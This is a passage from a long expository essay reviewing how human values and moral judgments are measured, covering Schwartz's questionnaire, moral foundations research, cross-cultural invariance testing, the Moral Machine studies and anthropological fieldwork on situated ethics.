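Schwartz treats his nineteen values as one way to divide the circle. He compares it to a colour wheel, on which one colour blends into the next, and says researchers may divide it into as many categories as they find useful. It is therefore hard to refute the theory by naming a value it leaves out, such as privacy, because a defender can always place that value between two existing ones.

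### The 57-item questionnaire

Schwartz's first questionnaire listed abstract words such as "equality" and "wealth", and respondents rated each as a guiding principle in their lives. It worked less well with teenagers and people with little schooling. In the later Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of other people and say how much each person is like them. For example, "It is important to her to have a good time" measures hedonism. The method relies on people being able to recognise their values in someone else, even if they have never put them into words.

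The current version has 57 descriptions, three for each of the nineteen values. Respondents rate each one from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Only two of the six answers express dissimilarity, because most people consider most values at least somewhat important and the scale needs finer steps at that end. Between 2017 and 2020, Schwartz and Cieciuch gathered answers from 53,472 people, using 32 language versions. Most of the samples were convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit, and in many countries the average age was under 25.

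A person's answers to the three items for a value should agree. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this agreement, averaged 0.70 across the nineteen values. The average was lowest for humility, at 0.47, and humility reached the modest threshold of 0.60 in only four of the 49 groups. A single user's humility score therefore depends heavily on which three sentences the questionnaire includes.

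Schwartz deliberately left settings out of the descriptions because he was measuring goals that hold across them. He accepts that people's priorities at work or with their families may vary around their general ones, and notes that researchers can measure this by changing the instructions. The standard questionnaire doesn't record this variation. This also matters when researchers use the questionnaire to check other methods, as *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) did with values that a language model had inferred from people's chats.

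### Correcting for how people use the scale

Some people choose high numbers for nearly everything and others rarely do. To compare priorities, researchers usually subtract each person's own average, which they call *centring*:

centred score = mean of the value's three items − mean of all 57 items

Lena and Omar are invented. Omar answers every item exactly one point lower than Lena. Her mean over all 57 items is 4.33 and his is 3.33. Here are four of their nineteen values:

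| Value | Lena's answers | Lena's mean | Omar's answers | Omar's mean | Centred score (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence-caring | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | +1.33 |
| Security-personal | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | +0.67 |
| Tradition | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | −0.67 |
| Power-dominance | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | −2.00 |

On the raw scores, Lena seems to value all four more than Omar does, but their profiles are identical after centring. Schwartz defends the correction by arguing that people act on trade-offs between values, so a value's importance relative to the others is what matters.

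If Omar just uses high numbers sparingly, centring corrects for that habit. But if he cares less than Lena about all of these things, centring removes a real difference between them. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, suggest that people with high averages may be more guided by values in general. They argue that this should matter for outcomes such as a sense of direction in life, and conclude that the average can be informative. It is hard to tell from one completed questionnaire which explanation is right.

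Centring also makes the scores depend on one another, because a person's nineteen centred scores always add up to zero. If Omar becomes religious and now answers 6, 5 and 6 on tradition, those three answers rise by nine points in total, and his overall mean rises by 9/57, or about 0.16. His centred score for caring then falls from 1.33 to about 1.18, although he answered those three items exactly as before. A program would be wrong to interpret this fall as a loss of concern for his friends.

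The centred scores have a similar order in most places. In the typical group in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, benevolence-caring scored +0.79 and power-dominance −1.40. Self-direction and universalism-concern also ranked near the top, and tradition near the bottom. Some of this order may come from the questionnaire's wording. The conformity item "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" is harder to agree with than an item about having a good time, because of the word "never". Someone who cared equally about conformity and pleasure could still agree more with the item about pleasure.

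### Moral Foundations Theory

Schwartz's list covers everything people pursue, including pleasure and wealth. Moral Foundations Theory covers only what people use to judge right and wrong. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004, and according to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, it makes four claims that evidence could refute:

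1. People are born with a "first draft" of morality.
2. Each culture edits the draft as children grow up.
3. Moral intuitions come first, and reasoning mostly follows.
4. There are several kinds of intuition, because our ancestors faced several kinds of social problem.

The original foundations in moral foundations theory were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory combines a universal starting point with local variation. In one study in India, Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Haidt and his colleagues would explain this as a local rule built on a concern for purity that people everywhere can feel.

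In 2023 Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised both the list and the questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Critics had complained that "fairness" mixed two ideas, so the team replaced it with *equality* (equal treatment and outcomes) and *proportionality* (rewards that match merit or effort). They wrote 116 candidate items, tried them in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and ended with 36, six per foundation. They then tested these on 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each, with samples balanced for age, gender and politics.

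The data supported dividing fairness into equality and proportionality. The correlation between people's scores on the two averaged only 0.21, and ranged from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. A person who says she values fairness may want everyone to earn the same or may want the hardest worker to earn the most, and a single fairness score would not show which.

The links between foundations also varied by country. In the United States, care and equality formed one cluster, and loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality formed another. American psychologists had treated a division like this as a basic feature of morality. But in 16 of the 19 countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand resembled the United States, while in Peru equality clustered with purity. The American pattern is clearly not universal, though some of these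 patterns may be noise, since there were only about 200 people per country.

Atari and colleagues mention liberty, honour and honesty as candidates to add to their list of six and, referring to Berlin, leave the total open. Like Schwartz's list, theirs can be revised, so evidence that it omits something counts more against the current version than against the whole approach.

### Whether the questions measure the same thing everywhere

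A difference between two countries' scores may come from the translation or from habits of answering, rather than from values. Researchers test for this with a model of how a person's answer arises:

answer = *a* + *b* × *v* + error

Here *v* is how much the person cares about the value, *b* is how strongly the item reflects it, and *a* is the answer a person would give if *v* were zero. *Measurement invariance* means that the model works the same way in every group, and it comes in degrees. *Configural* invariance means that the same items belong to the same value in each group. *Metric* invariance also requires *b* to be the same, and *scalar* invariance requires both *b* and *a* to be the same.

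Suppose two women in different countries care equally about tradition, so that *v* is 3 for both, and *b* is 1 in both countries. If the translated sentence sounds milder in the second country, *a* might be 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Ignoring error, the women would answer 3.5 and 4.5, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the second was more traditional, a mistake that only scalar invariance rules out.

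Schwartz and Cieciuch found metric invariance across all 49 groups for three of the four broad sets of values. The fourth set, achievement and the two power values, came close to it only after they adjusted the model. None showed scalar invariance. Researchers can therefore compare how tradition relates to, say, churchgoing in Brazil and Korea, but can't safely conclude that Brazilians value tradition more.

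The model for achievement and power was an exception, fitting worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people who face scarcity make fewer distinctions between kinds of self-interest. If so, the boundaries between these categories depend partly on living conditions, which slightly supports the situated view.

Other versions of the questionnaire have a mixed record. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that analysts could separate only seven of the ten values using the 21-item version in the European Social Survey, again with metric but not scalar invariance. According to *Revision and cross-cultural adaptation of the Human Values Scale for self-completion modes*, the survey has used a new scale since its 2025–26 round, which creates a break in the series. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the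 Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the 57-item version to 9,590 people in China and found that it measured all nineteen values consistently.

Tests of the original moral foundations questionnaire have produced conflicting results. Atari and colleagues cite a test across 27 countries in which the short form failed. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019) tested the short form in 30 societies and reported in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* that the five foundations held, although the items reflected them to different degrees in Western and non-Western countries. Atari and colleagues object that this analysis sorted societies into only two groups.

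For their own questionnaire, Atari and colleagues used a less strict method, which allows a comparison if no more than 25% of the item parameters differ between countries. Five foundations passed, with loyalty just under the limit at 24.6%. Purity failed because 39.5% of its baselines (the *a* in the equation) differed. The worst item compared the body to a temple with something sacred inside, which people of different religions could easily interpret differently.

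Even a good result on such tests leaves a problem that Lena and Omar illustrate. Japan had the lowest average of the 19 countries on every foundation except purity, and Egypt had the highest on every foundation except authority. On care, Japan scored 3.03 and Egypt 4.38. But Japan's average over all six foundations was 2.73 and Egypt's was 4.18, so care was 0.30 above the average in Japan and 0.20 above it in Egypt. Relative to the other foundations, care therefore scored slightly higher in Japan. It seems more likely that many Japanese respondents avoid the top of the scale than that they care less about morality of every kind. An invariance test would have difficulty separating these explanations, because a habit that lowers all answers by the same amount produces the same scores as a lower level of every foundation.

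Schwartz and Cieciuch take metric invariance to suggest "virtually the same meaning of values" across their groups, which is more than the test can establish. The test shows that people who agree with one tradition item tend to agree with the others, to about the same degree in each group. They could still have very different traditions in mind. The test also doesn't compare individuals. Two neighbours may both answer 6 to an item about keeping up family traditions when one is thinking of Sunday lunch and the other of whom her daughter should marry.

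### Variation within and between countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how much of the variation in values lies between countries. They used three datasets, each from a different questionnaire: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. In all three, they found more agreement than disagreement between countries about value priorities, and they concluded that culture does not determine values in any strong sense. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence as highly important. Conformity was the only value on which people agreed within countries but differed between them, as one would expect of a shared national culture.

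One objection is that people may rate themselves against their neighbours, which would make countries look more alike than they are. For example, a woman who calls herself moderately traditional in Copenhagen might seem radical in Cairo. Fischer and Schwartz checked for this and for habits in how people use the scale, and ruled out both as explanations for the similarity.

The analysis compares the variance within countries with the variance between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a value score has a variance of 0.9 within countries and that the country averages have a variance of 0.1. Differences between countries then account for 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%, of the total variance. The typical gap between two people from the same country is √(2 × 0.9), or about 1.34 points, and between two people from different countries it is √(2 × 1.0), or about 1.41. Knowing a user's nationality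 would barely help a designer predict that user's score.

All of this is consistent with Schwartz's theory, which allows large differences between individuals. Schwartz and Cieciuch also describe each person's own order of values as "relatively enduring", but testing that claim requires measuring the same people more than once. The data from many countries support one part of the case for studying individuals, because they show that knowing a person's society is a poor substitute for asking her about her values.

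### Ethnographic records

Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse did not use self-ratings in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). According to their theory, *morality as cooperation*, moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of living together. The theory predicts that seven kinds of behaviour will count as good wherever they occur: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property.

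They searched more than 600 ethnographic sources on 60 societies, chosen from different cultural regions so that neighbours who had copied one another would not dominate the sample. For each passage that mentioned one of the seven behaviours, readers recorded whether people in that society considered the behaviour good or bad. Of 962 such judgments, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired someone who stole openly, because it showed that he wasn't afraid of others.

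This is stronger evidence of recurring themes than any questionnaire provides, because nobody in these societies had to respond to a psychologist's wording. Still, Curry and his colleagues looked only for behaviours that their theory predicted, so the study can't show that the seven make up all or even most of morality. Atari and colleagues object that the list leaves out purity. The categories are also very broad. Every society may approve of helping relatives while disagreeing about who counts as a relative, how much help they are due and whether they come before the law. Confucius and the governor disagreed about the stolen sheep, but both would have agreed with all seven rules. The themes were common but not present in every record, and a theme's absence from an ethnography is hard to interpret, since the author may have been interested in something else.

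Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies in *Moral Universals* (2024). They made a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven behaviours and used a computer to count those words in passages about morality. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most societies and in all regions, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food. The counts agreed reasonably well with the earlier hand coding.

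Counting words gives weaker evidence than a reader's judgment. The word "brave" adds to the total for bravery whether the passage approves of bravery or not. Ethnographers, who mostly wrote in English, may also have used "loyalty" or "property" for local ideas that don't quite match. So the larger sample shows that these topics come up widely, but the evidence that people approve of the behaviours still comes mainly from the 60 societies.

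### Accidents and intentions in ten societies

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016), H. Clark Barrett and colleagues studied how people reach moral judgments rather than which values they hold. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or farmers, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine.

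The participants heard short stories about a theft, a physical injury, the poisoning of a water supply and the breaking of a food taboo. In some versions the person acted on purpose and in others by accident. For example, a man might take a stranger's bag to steal it, or because he thought it was his own. Participants then said how bad the act was.

In Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village, people judged intentional acts much more harshly than accidental ones. In most of the other societies the gap was smaller, and on Yasawa intention made very little difference. The gap also depended on the act. People often judged poisoning the water to be very bad even when it was accidental. Self-defence and necessity made an act seem less bad nearly everywhere, but insanity or an honest mistake did so much less consistently.

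All ten societies would presumably agree that stealing is wrong, and they might score similarly on a questionnaire about property. They would still disagree about whether the man with the wrong bag had done something bad. Lists of values miss this difference because it concerns how people apply a value to a case.

The main objection is that the study had only about 32 people per society, responding to brief stories about strangers. Some Pacific societies also discourage people from guessing what others are thinking. A Yasawan might notice that the man made a mistake and still consider it improper to base a judgment on it. That would still be a moral difference, but a different one from failing to see that intentions matter. The results also don't show that people within any one society agree with one another.

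### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2018) reports results from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each visitor saw 13 pairs of outcomes, such as the car staying on course and killing two elderly pedestrians or swerving and killing a child. The pairs varied in nine features, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

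The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three broad groups, called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which included Japan and China, and stronger in the Southern group, which included much of Latin America. The Southern group had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

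In a 2020 follow-up, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, Awad and colleagues used three versions of the trolley problem. Overall, 81% of participants accepted diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one, 72% accepted diverting it onto a looping track where one person's body would stop it, and 51% accepted pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. The three sacrifices ranked in the same order of acceptability in every country, although the percentage accepting each one differed considerably. This is some of the best evidence that moral judgments have a partly shared structure.

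Visitors to the website chose to take part, and most of those who gave personal details were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, so the averages don't represent whole countries. A more basic objection is that the site forced people to discriminate. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) gave participants similar dilemmas with the option to treat people equally, and most chose it for features such as sex, age and status. Someone who believes that all lives count equally couldn't say so on the original site, and her answers would have looked like mild preferences for certain kinds of people.

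The same averages can also come from individuals who decide in very different ways. Imagine two countries where people spare the young in 75% of dilemmas. In the first, three quarters of the people always spare the young and the rest always spare the old. One answer from a person would be enough to predict all her others, and a fixed weight for age would describe her well. In the second, everyone spares the young in three dilemmas out of four, and the choice depends on who else is on the road. A person's first answer would barely help predict her next, and an interviewer would have to find out what made the fourth case different. With only 13 decisions per visit and nine features changing at once, the website gathered far too little from each person to show which pattern she followed.

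## What anthropologists found by living with people

The Moral Machine collected a few decisions from each of a very large number of strangers. Anthropologists, by contrast, usually live with a few dozen or a few hundred people for a year or more, learn their language, join in their work and ceremonies, and watch them deal with many moral problems. Defenders of situated values rely heavily on this evidence because a fieldworker can see what honesty or loyalty requires between two particular people, and sometimes sees that requirement change.

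### Cultural relativism

Franz Boas, who did much to shape American anthropology, used cultural relativism mainly to avoid mistakes. In 1889 he examined reports that speakers of some Native American languages pronounced the same word differently at different times. Linguists had taken this as a sign that the languages were primitive. Boas argued that the speakers were consistent, and that the linguists heard variation because they were sorting the sounds into the categories of their own languages. An observer can make the same mistake about values. If he has a single category for "privacy", he may call Ines inconsistent when she is following a distinction he doesn't make. Some people are inconsistent, but the observer should check his own categories first.

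Boas's student Melville Herskovits turned the method into a political position while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He wrote the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), which makes three claims:

1. People develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures.
2. Nobody has discovered a scientific way to rank cultures.
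3. Standards are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration based on one culture's morality will not suit all of humanity.

The second claim does little to support the demand for respect, since someone who cannot rank cultures has no more reason to respect all of them than none. Herskovits also hoped that a people's "underlying cultural values" might restrain a government that conquered its neighbours. The anthropologist Julian Steward suspected this was a loophole for excluding Germany from the general tolerance, and asked whether his colleagues now approved of India's caste system and America's racial one. The historical part of the statement is stronger. Herskovits pointed out that colonial powers had used supposedly absolute values to justify taking away other peoples' control of their own affairs. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's *Human rights* recommends rereading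 the statement as a comment on the political conditions in which people write universal lists.

The American Anthropological Association's members reversed its position in the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), which takes the Universal Declaration as its "base line" and adds collective rights. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* says that Herskovits had written in a personal capacity, although the association's journal had printed his text as a submission from its executive board. The members had changed their view of what anthropologists should stand up for, but anthropologists had not found that cultures agreed more than Herskovits thought. The 2020 statement still describes wide variation in how societies define a person and balance individual against collective rights.

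### Kleinman's local moral worlds

The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman uses the term *local world* in his lectures *Experience and Its Moral Modes* (Kleinman, 1998) for a village, neighbourhood, workplace, family or network in which people deal with one another every day. He calls such a world moral because the people in it have important things to lose, gain or protect, such as status, relationships, money or hopes of salvation. He contrasts this with "ethical discourse", in which professionals debate general principles. For example, doctors' ethics committees discuss autonomy, beneficence and justice, while a patient's family may worry about who will lose a job to look after her.

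His main Chinese case comes from Hunan, where he worked with Joan Kleinman. In 1980 he interviewed 100 outpatients whom Chinese doctors had diagnosed with neurasthenia, or nervous exhaustion. By American criteria, 87 of them had major depression. But the patients complained mostly of physical symptoms, and many linked their troubles to the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political persecution that had ended in 1976. The Kleinmans concentrated on three common symptoms, dizziness, fatigue and pain, and concluded that these also served as metaphors for the disorientation, exhaustion and hurt of those years. A patient could tell a doctor that she had been dizzy since 1968, and so accuse her persecutors without making a political statement.

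Fatigue and pain accompany depression in many countries, so the symptoms alone don't show that patients were making a veiled accusation. The interpretation depends on what they said about when the trouble began and whom they blamed. Interviews with equally depressed patients who had not been persecuted would be a useful check. But if the Kleinmans are right, their patients would have been hard to study with a questionnaire, because someone who is afraid to criticise officials in front of her doctor is unlikely to do so on a form.

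Kleinman also quotes two people who drew similar lessons from different lives. A 52-year-old unemployed executive in New York had lost his job after twenty years with one firm, been through a serious car accident, lost a daughter to suicide and developed heart disease. He concluded that the only preparation was to be wary all the time. A 68-year-old intellectual in Beijing said the family had passed down a warning to be careful since the Warlord Period, but it had not saved a son from being killed. Both would probably score high on Schwartz's security value, though the executive watches for trouble at work, at home and in his own body, while the family in Beijing expects political conditions to turn against it. The score would still capture something they share, and Kleinman presents the two as facing a common human problem.

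He defines "moral" very broadly, to cover anything that matters to people. He accepts that what is at stake in a local world may be corrupt or even inhuman, and writes that "the moral may be unethical". If an interviewer asked a user only what she stood to lose, the answers would therefore include her fears and ambitions along with her values, and the interviewer would still have to ask which of these she thought worthy.

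### Moral breakdown

Jarrett Zigon thinks that people are seldom conscious of their values. In an article from 2007 he distinguished *morality*, by which he means mainly the habits that let someone behave acceptably without thinking, from *ethics*, the reflection that begins when those habits fail. He calls the failure a *moral breakdown*. The idea comes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who observed that a carpenter pays no attention to a hammer until it breaks. In Zigon's version:

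1. A person acts from habit.
2. An event, or another person, makes the habit unworkable.
3. She steps back and asks what she ought to do.
4. She finds a response she can live with, which in time becomes a habit.

Zigon later did fieldwork at a Russian Orthodox Church rehabilitation centre for heroin users near St Petersburg. Many residents had HIV. He took part in daily life there and interviewed residents and staff. The residents prayed, confessed, did chores and talked through their pasts, and they described this as working on themselves. Zigon inferred that the programme gave people a long period of deliberate reflection so that they could leave with new habits. He also argued that the Church, although it opposed liberal values, was training people in the self-discipline that Russia's new market economy required. That argument is harder to check because it concerns an effect that neither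 the priests nor the residents intended.

If Zigon is right, the best time to ask Ines about privacy is just after the scam, when reading her father's messages has forced her to think about it. But she may be forming a value as she speaks, so the interviewer may learn nothing about what she valued the month before.

The theory also seems to understate how often people reflect. Millions of people follow religious rules about food, dress and prayer every day without any crisis. They often do so from habit, as Zigon could reply, but a shopper who checks a label for a forbidden ingredient is thinking about the rule.

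### Ordinary ethics

Michael Lambek and Veena Das go further and deny that ethical conduct requires conscious thought at all. Laidlaw (2017), in *Ethics / morality*, traces their position to the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What someone is doing depends partly on the concepts she acts with. Handing over money can be a gift, a bribe or a repayment.
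2. These concepts come with standards. A gift can be stingy, and a repayment can be late.
3. So even habitual actions are open to judgment by such standards.
4. So ethics is present in human action generally, and a researcher should look for it in daily life.

Das has worked for many years in low-income neighbourhoods of Delhi. In a 2010 chapter, she follows a Hindu man and a Muslim woman who married despite the hostility between their communities. His relatives made room for the marriage through small adjustments to the household's routines, without adopting a principle of tolerance, and Das sees the ethics of the case in those adjustments. The same relatives might well have expressed disapproval in answer to a survey question about Hindus marrying Muslims.

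This can be reconciled with Boenink and Kudina's point that someone who drives to work out of habit is not ranking comfort above sustainability. Other people can judge the drive by standards of sustainability even if the driver never considered them. Watching someone's habits therefore reveals which standards apply to her, but not necessarily which ones she would endorse.

Critics ask what the word "ethical" adds if all action is ethical. They worry that the study of ethics will turn back into the study of social life in general. Das is also suspicious of anyone who claims to represent a higher good, whether a state, a religious institution or an individual with a formal programme of self-improvement. Her critics reply that this prejudges what counts as ethics, because a monk's vows may be central to his moral outlook, and an anthropologist who excludes them describes only the ethics she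 approves of.

### Rules and freedom

For most of the twentieth century, anthropologists treated morality as a set of rules that society gives to its members. John Ladd's 1957 study of the Navajo, for example, set out their "moral code" as a collection of principles about what people ought to do. Anthropologists took this view largely from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that moral rules have a special authority and that people also come to want what the rules require. *Towards a Critical Moral Anthropology* (Fassin, 2012) summarizes Durkheim's view as "duty plus desire".

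Laidlaw grants that this produced good descriptions of kinship duties, witchcraft accusations and economic cooperation, but he objects that it reduces freedom to how willingly people do what society requires. It is little help in understanding people who doubt their society's values or are torn between two of them. He prefers the later work of Michel Foucault, for whom freedom is the ability to step back from one's conduct, examine it and try to change. Foucault distinguished between the rules a person has learned, what she actually does, and what kind of person she is trying to become. An interviewer could ask about each of these separately.

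Laidlaw did his fieldwork with Jains in Jaipur, India, many of them gem traders. The highest Jain ideal is to renounce the world and harm no living thing, down to insects and smaller organisms. Nobody can fully live up to it while running a business and cooking for a family. Laidlaw saw lay Jains choose which fasts and vows to undertake and for how long, and take part in rites of confession for harms that most people would never notice. He inferred that they were using the ideal to examine and reshape themselves. A rule can serve this purpose well even if everyone breaks it daily, though on Durkheim's account such a rule would be a failure.

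Durkheim's defenders can answer that the community provides the fasts people choose from and admires those who complete them. Laidlaw accepts that freedom is always limited and that its forms vary between societies. Other anthropologists worry that "freedom" is a Western preoccupation. He replies that Westerners have never agreed about it and that ideas of freedom are common elsewhere. The dispute would be easier to settle if fieldworkers more often compared neighbours who had the same upbringing and the same fasts to choose from. If those neighbours choose differently and can explain why, we can't learn much about either of them from the code they share.

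### The Urapmin

In the early 1990s, Joel Robbins lived with the Urapmin, a group of about 390 people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. No Western missionary had ever settled among them, but some Urapmin had studied at mission schools elsewhere. The whole community converted after a Christian revival spread through the region in 1977. Robbins learned the language, attended church services and listened to people discuss their sins. He reported his findings in *Becoming Sinners* (2004).

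In the older Urapmin morality, people had to balance what Robbins translates as willfulness and lawfulness. To found a village or make a large garden, a leader had to push others into joining him, which meant drawing them away from other relationships. This was willful, and he had to make up for it by respecting other people's claims and observing taboos. But without willfulness there would have been no villages. The Christianity the Urapmin adopted condemned willfulness altogether, along with the anger it provokes. People still needed gardens, houses and marriages, so they went on pushing one another, but now they considered it sinful.

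Robbins saw the Urapmin confess frequently and hold long dances in which the Holy Spirit was supposed to enter the dancers and throw out their sins. The relief didn't last. He concluded that they were living with two value systems they could not combine. The older one valued relationships most, while the newer one valued the individual most, because each person is saved alone. One informant explained that a wife can't break off a piece of her faith and give it to her husband.

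Ratings would probably miss this. Suppose an Urapmin man rates both leadership and obedience as very important, but regards each act of leadership as a reason to confess. His grandfather might have struck a balance between the two and given the same ratings, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the man had struck a balance too.

Robbins's account faces two serious objections. The first is that members of charismatic churches in many countries call themselves sinners, partly because the service requires it, so public confession may overstate private distress. Robbins's long stay helps answer this, since he also heard how people talked outside church. In 2010, Mark Mosko raised the second objection, arguing that Melanesian Christianity is less individualist than Robbins supposes, because a person who hands over sins and receives the Spirit is taking part in an exchange much like the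 older exchanges of gifts. If so, the Urapmin had one system with new contents. Robbins and Mosko disagree largely over how to interpret the same rituals, so more descriptions of the rituals may not settle the question.

Robbins also used the case to suggest when each side in the dispute about rules is right. People mostly reproduce their society's values when those values fit together, as Durkheim expected. When important values conflict, people become aware that they have to choose, and the freedom Laidlaw described becomes visible. This is a sensible compromise, and it implies that an interviewer will learn most about an individual where her values conflict.

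### Mattingly's families

Cheryl Mattingly studied moral change on a smaller scale. *Experimental Soccer and the Good Life* (Mattingly, 2015) draws on Boundary Crossing, a project that began in 1997 and spent 15 years following African American families in Los Angeles who were raising children with serious illnesses and disabilities. Around fifty families took part, and the researchers also studied the children's clinicians. Mattingly's book *Moral Laboratories* concentrates on five families.

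The book opens with a mother called Tanya, who was determined that other people should see her son as capable. When she watched him play soccer, she realised that she herself had underestimated him and the community around him. The sight moved her every time, but she also asked herself, in some anguish, how she could have failed to see what they could do. Mattingly's interpretation is that the experience gave Tanya new hopes for her child and challenged her understanding of herself as a good mother.

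Mattingly calls such settings moral laboratories because parents try out a way of living without knowing how it will turn out. This is close to Dewey's view that people test their values by acting on them. Mattingly also disagrees with Zigon about when change happens. In *Ordinary possibility, transcendent immanence, and responsive ethics* (Mattingly), she treats ordinary life as the best place to look for new moral possibilities and pays more attention to small events than to crises.

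A defender of fixed values could say that Tanya only learned a fact. She always wanted her son to have a full life, and she found out that he could do more than she had thought. Her anguish doesn't settle the question, because people can also feel anguish when they fail by a standard they have always held. If she simply signed him up for more activities afterward, her new belief about what he could do would explain it. If she used to think that a good mother prevents risks and began to think that a good mother takes them, then her idea of good mothering had changed. Mattingly spent years with the family, so she could look for this difference in a way that a researcher who met Tanya once could not.

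### How anthropologists interpret a story

Researchers who use *narrative* methods assume that people explain what matters to them by telling stories. They record someone's account of an event, often several times over months or years, and ask where the account begins, who is responsible for what, which episodes the speaker leaves out, and whether the story changes with the audience. Researchers who use *phenomenological* methods try to describe an experience as it seemed to the person who had it, before explaining it by class, culture or brain chemistry. In practice the two approaches overlap. Phenomenological anthropologists have no shared procedure, and Laidlaw notes that they follow different philosophers whose ideas aren't always compatible.

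Kleinman reports an exchange that shows why the telling matters. In 1997 Julia Raiskin, then a Harvard student, was studying a psychiatric telephone service in Moscow. Two psychotherapists were telling her about a professor who had helped the Soviet state label dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". One remarked that the other, a woman, had headed a department at a KGB hospital. The woman denied that it was the KGB and said it was all many years ago. She said "sluggish schizophrenia" was a diagnosis like any other, then that no reasonable person would have spoken out in those years, and then that a few months in hospital were better than a life in Siberia. When her colleague disagreed, she went back to work.

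Within a few minutes she had offered a denial, an excuse and a justification, which are hard to reconcile because she needed no excuse if the diagnosis was legitimate. A narrative analyst would take this as a sign that she felt accused of breaking a standard she could not entirely reject. An interviewer who had met her alone would probably have heard only the first version. But a colleague's taunts may have made her say things she did not believe, so the last version isn't necessarily the true one.

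Some anthropologists argue that moral experience goes beyond what people can put into words. Dyring, Mattingly and Louw write in *The Question of ‘Moral Engines’* that people sometimes find that their familiar concepts fail to capture what they have been through. This is plausible, and a reason to distrust one-word answers. But it also makes the anthropologist's account hard to correct, since the person it describes may be unable to say what is wrong with it.

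### Few cases, one observer

Five families can't show how common Tanya's experience is. The book might read much the same whether five of the fifty families had that experience or forty-five did. This matters less for understanding Tanya, because fifteen years of visits provide far more evidence about her than a survey of fifty thousand people would. The main question then is whether Mattingly has described her correctly.

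That is difficult to check, because most field studies have a single observer. One exception is Tepoztlán, a Mexican village that Robert Redfield studied in the 1920s and Oscar Lewis in the 1940s. Redfield described a harmonious community, while Lewis found suspicion, violence and envy. The village had changed in the meantime, but Redfield later wrote that the main reason was that he had been asking what the villagers enjoyed, and Lewis what they suffered from. Kleinman openly makes a similar choice, stressing danger and suffering to counterbalance what he sees as American sentimentality, though he admits that joy and humour are just as important. Fassin argues more generally that anthropologists' moral commitments affect which subjects they choose and how they interpret them. He notes that a few decades ago they wrote about kinship and myth and largely ignored war, prisons and trauma, although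 all of these existed.

Anthropologists also rarely test their accounts by prediction, though it would not be hard. Before returning to the field, Robbins could have predicted in writing which of several disputes would lead to a confession and who would make it, and asked someone who had only the villagers' questionnaire answers to do the same. Many anthropologists would object that their aim is to understand people, and that an account can make sense of a choice nobody could have foreseen. That may be so, but it leaves readers little to judge an account by except how convincing it sounds. Anyone who wants to use the account to act on a person's behalf needs the stricter test of prediction.

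### Universals

The anthropologist Donald Brown thought that his colleagues had exaggerated how much cultures differ. In *Human Universals* (1991), he argued that later research had undermined several famous examples, including Margaret Mead's account of carefree Samoan teenagers and the claim that the Hopi language had no concept of time. He also described a "Universal People" who have every trait that, as far as he knew, all human societies share. They distinguish right from wrong, return favours, admire generosity, make promises, and forbid murder and rape.

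Some items on the list are less informative than they seem. If "murder" means wrongful killing, then any society that forbids some killing forbids murder, and the real disagreements are over feuds, executions and infanticide. Clifford Geertz had made this kind of criticism in 1966, arguing that universals tend to be either empty or not universal. He was too sweeping. One can easily imagine a society that despised generosity, so it is informative that nobody has found one. Brown's evidence, like the coded archives that Curry and his colleagues used, is limited by what earlier fieldworkers noticed.

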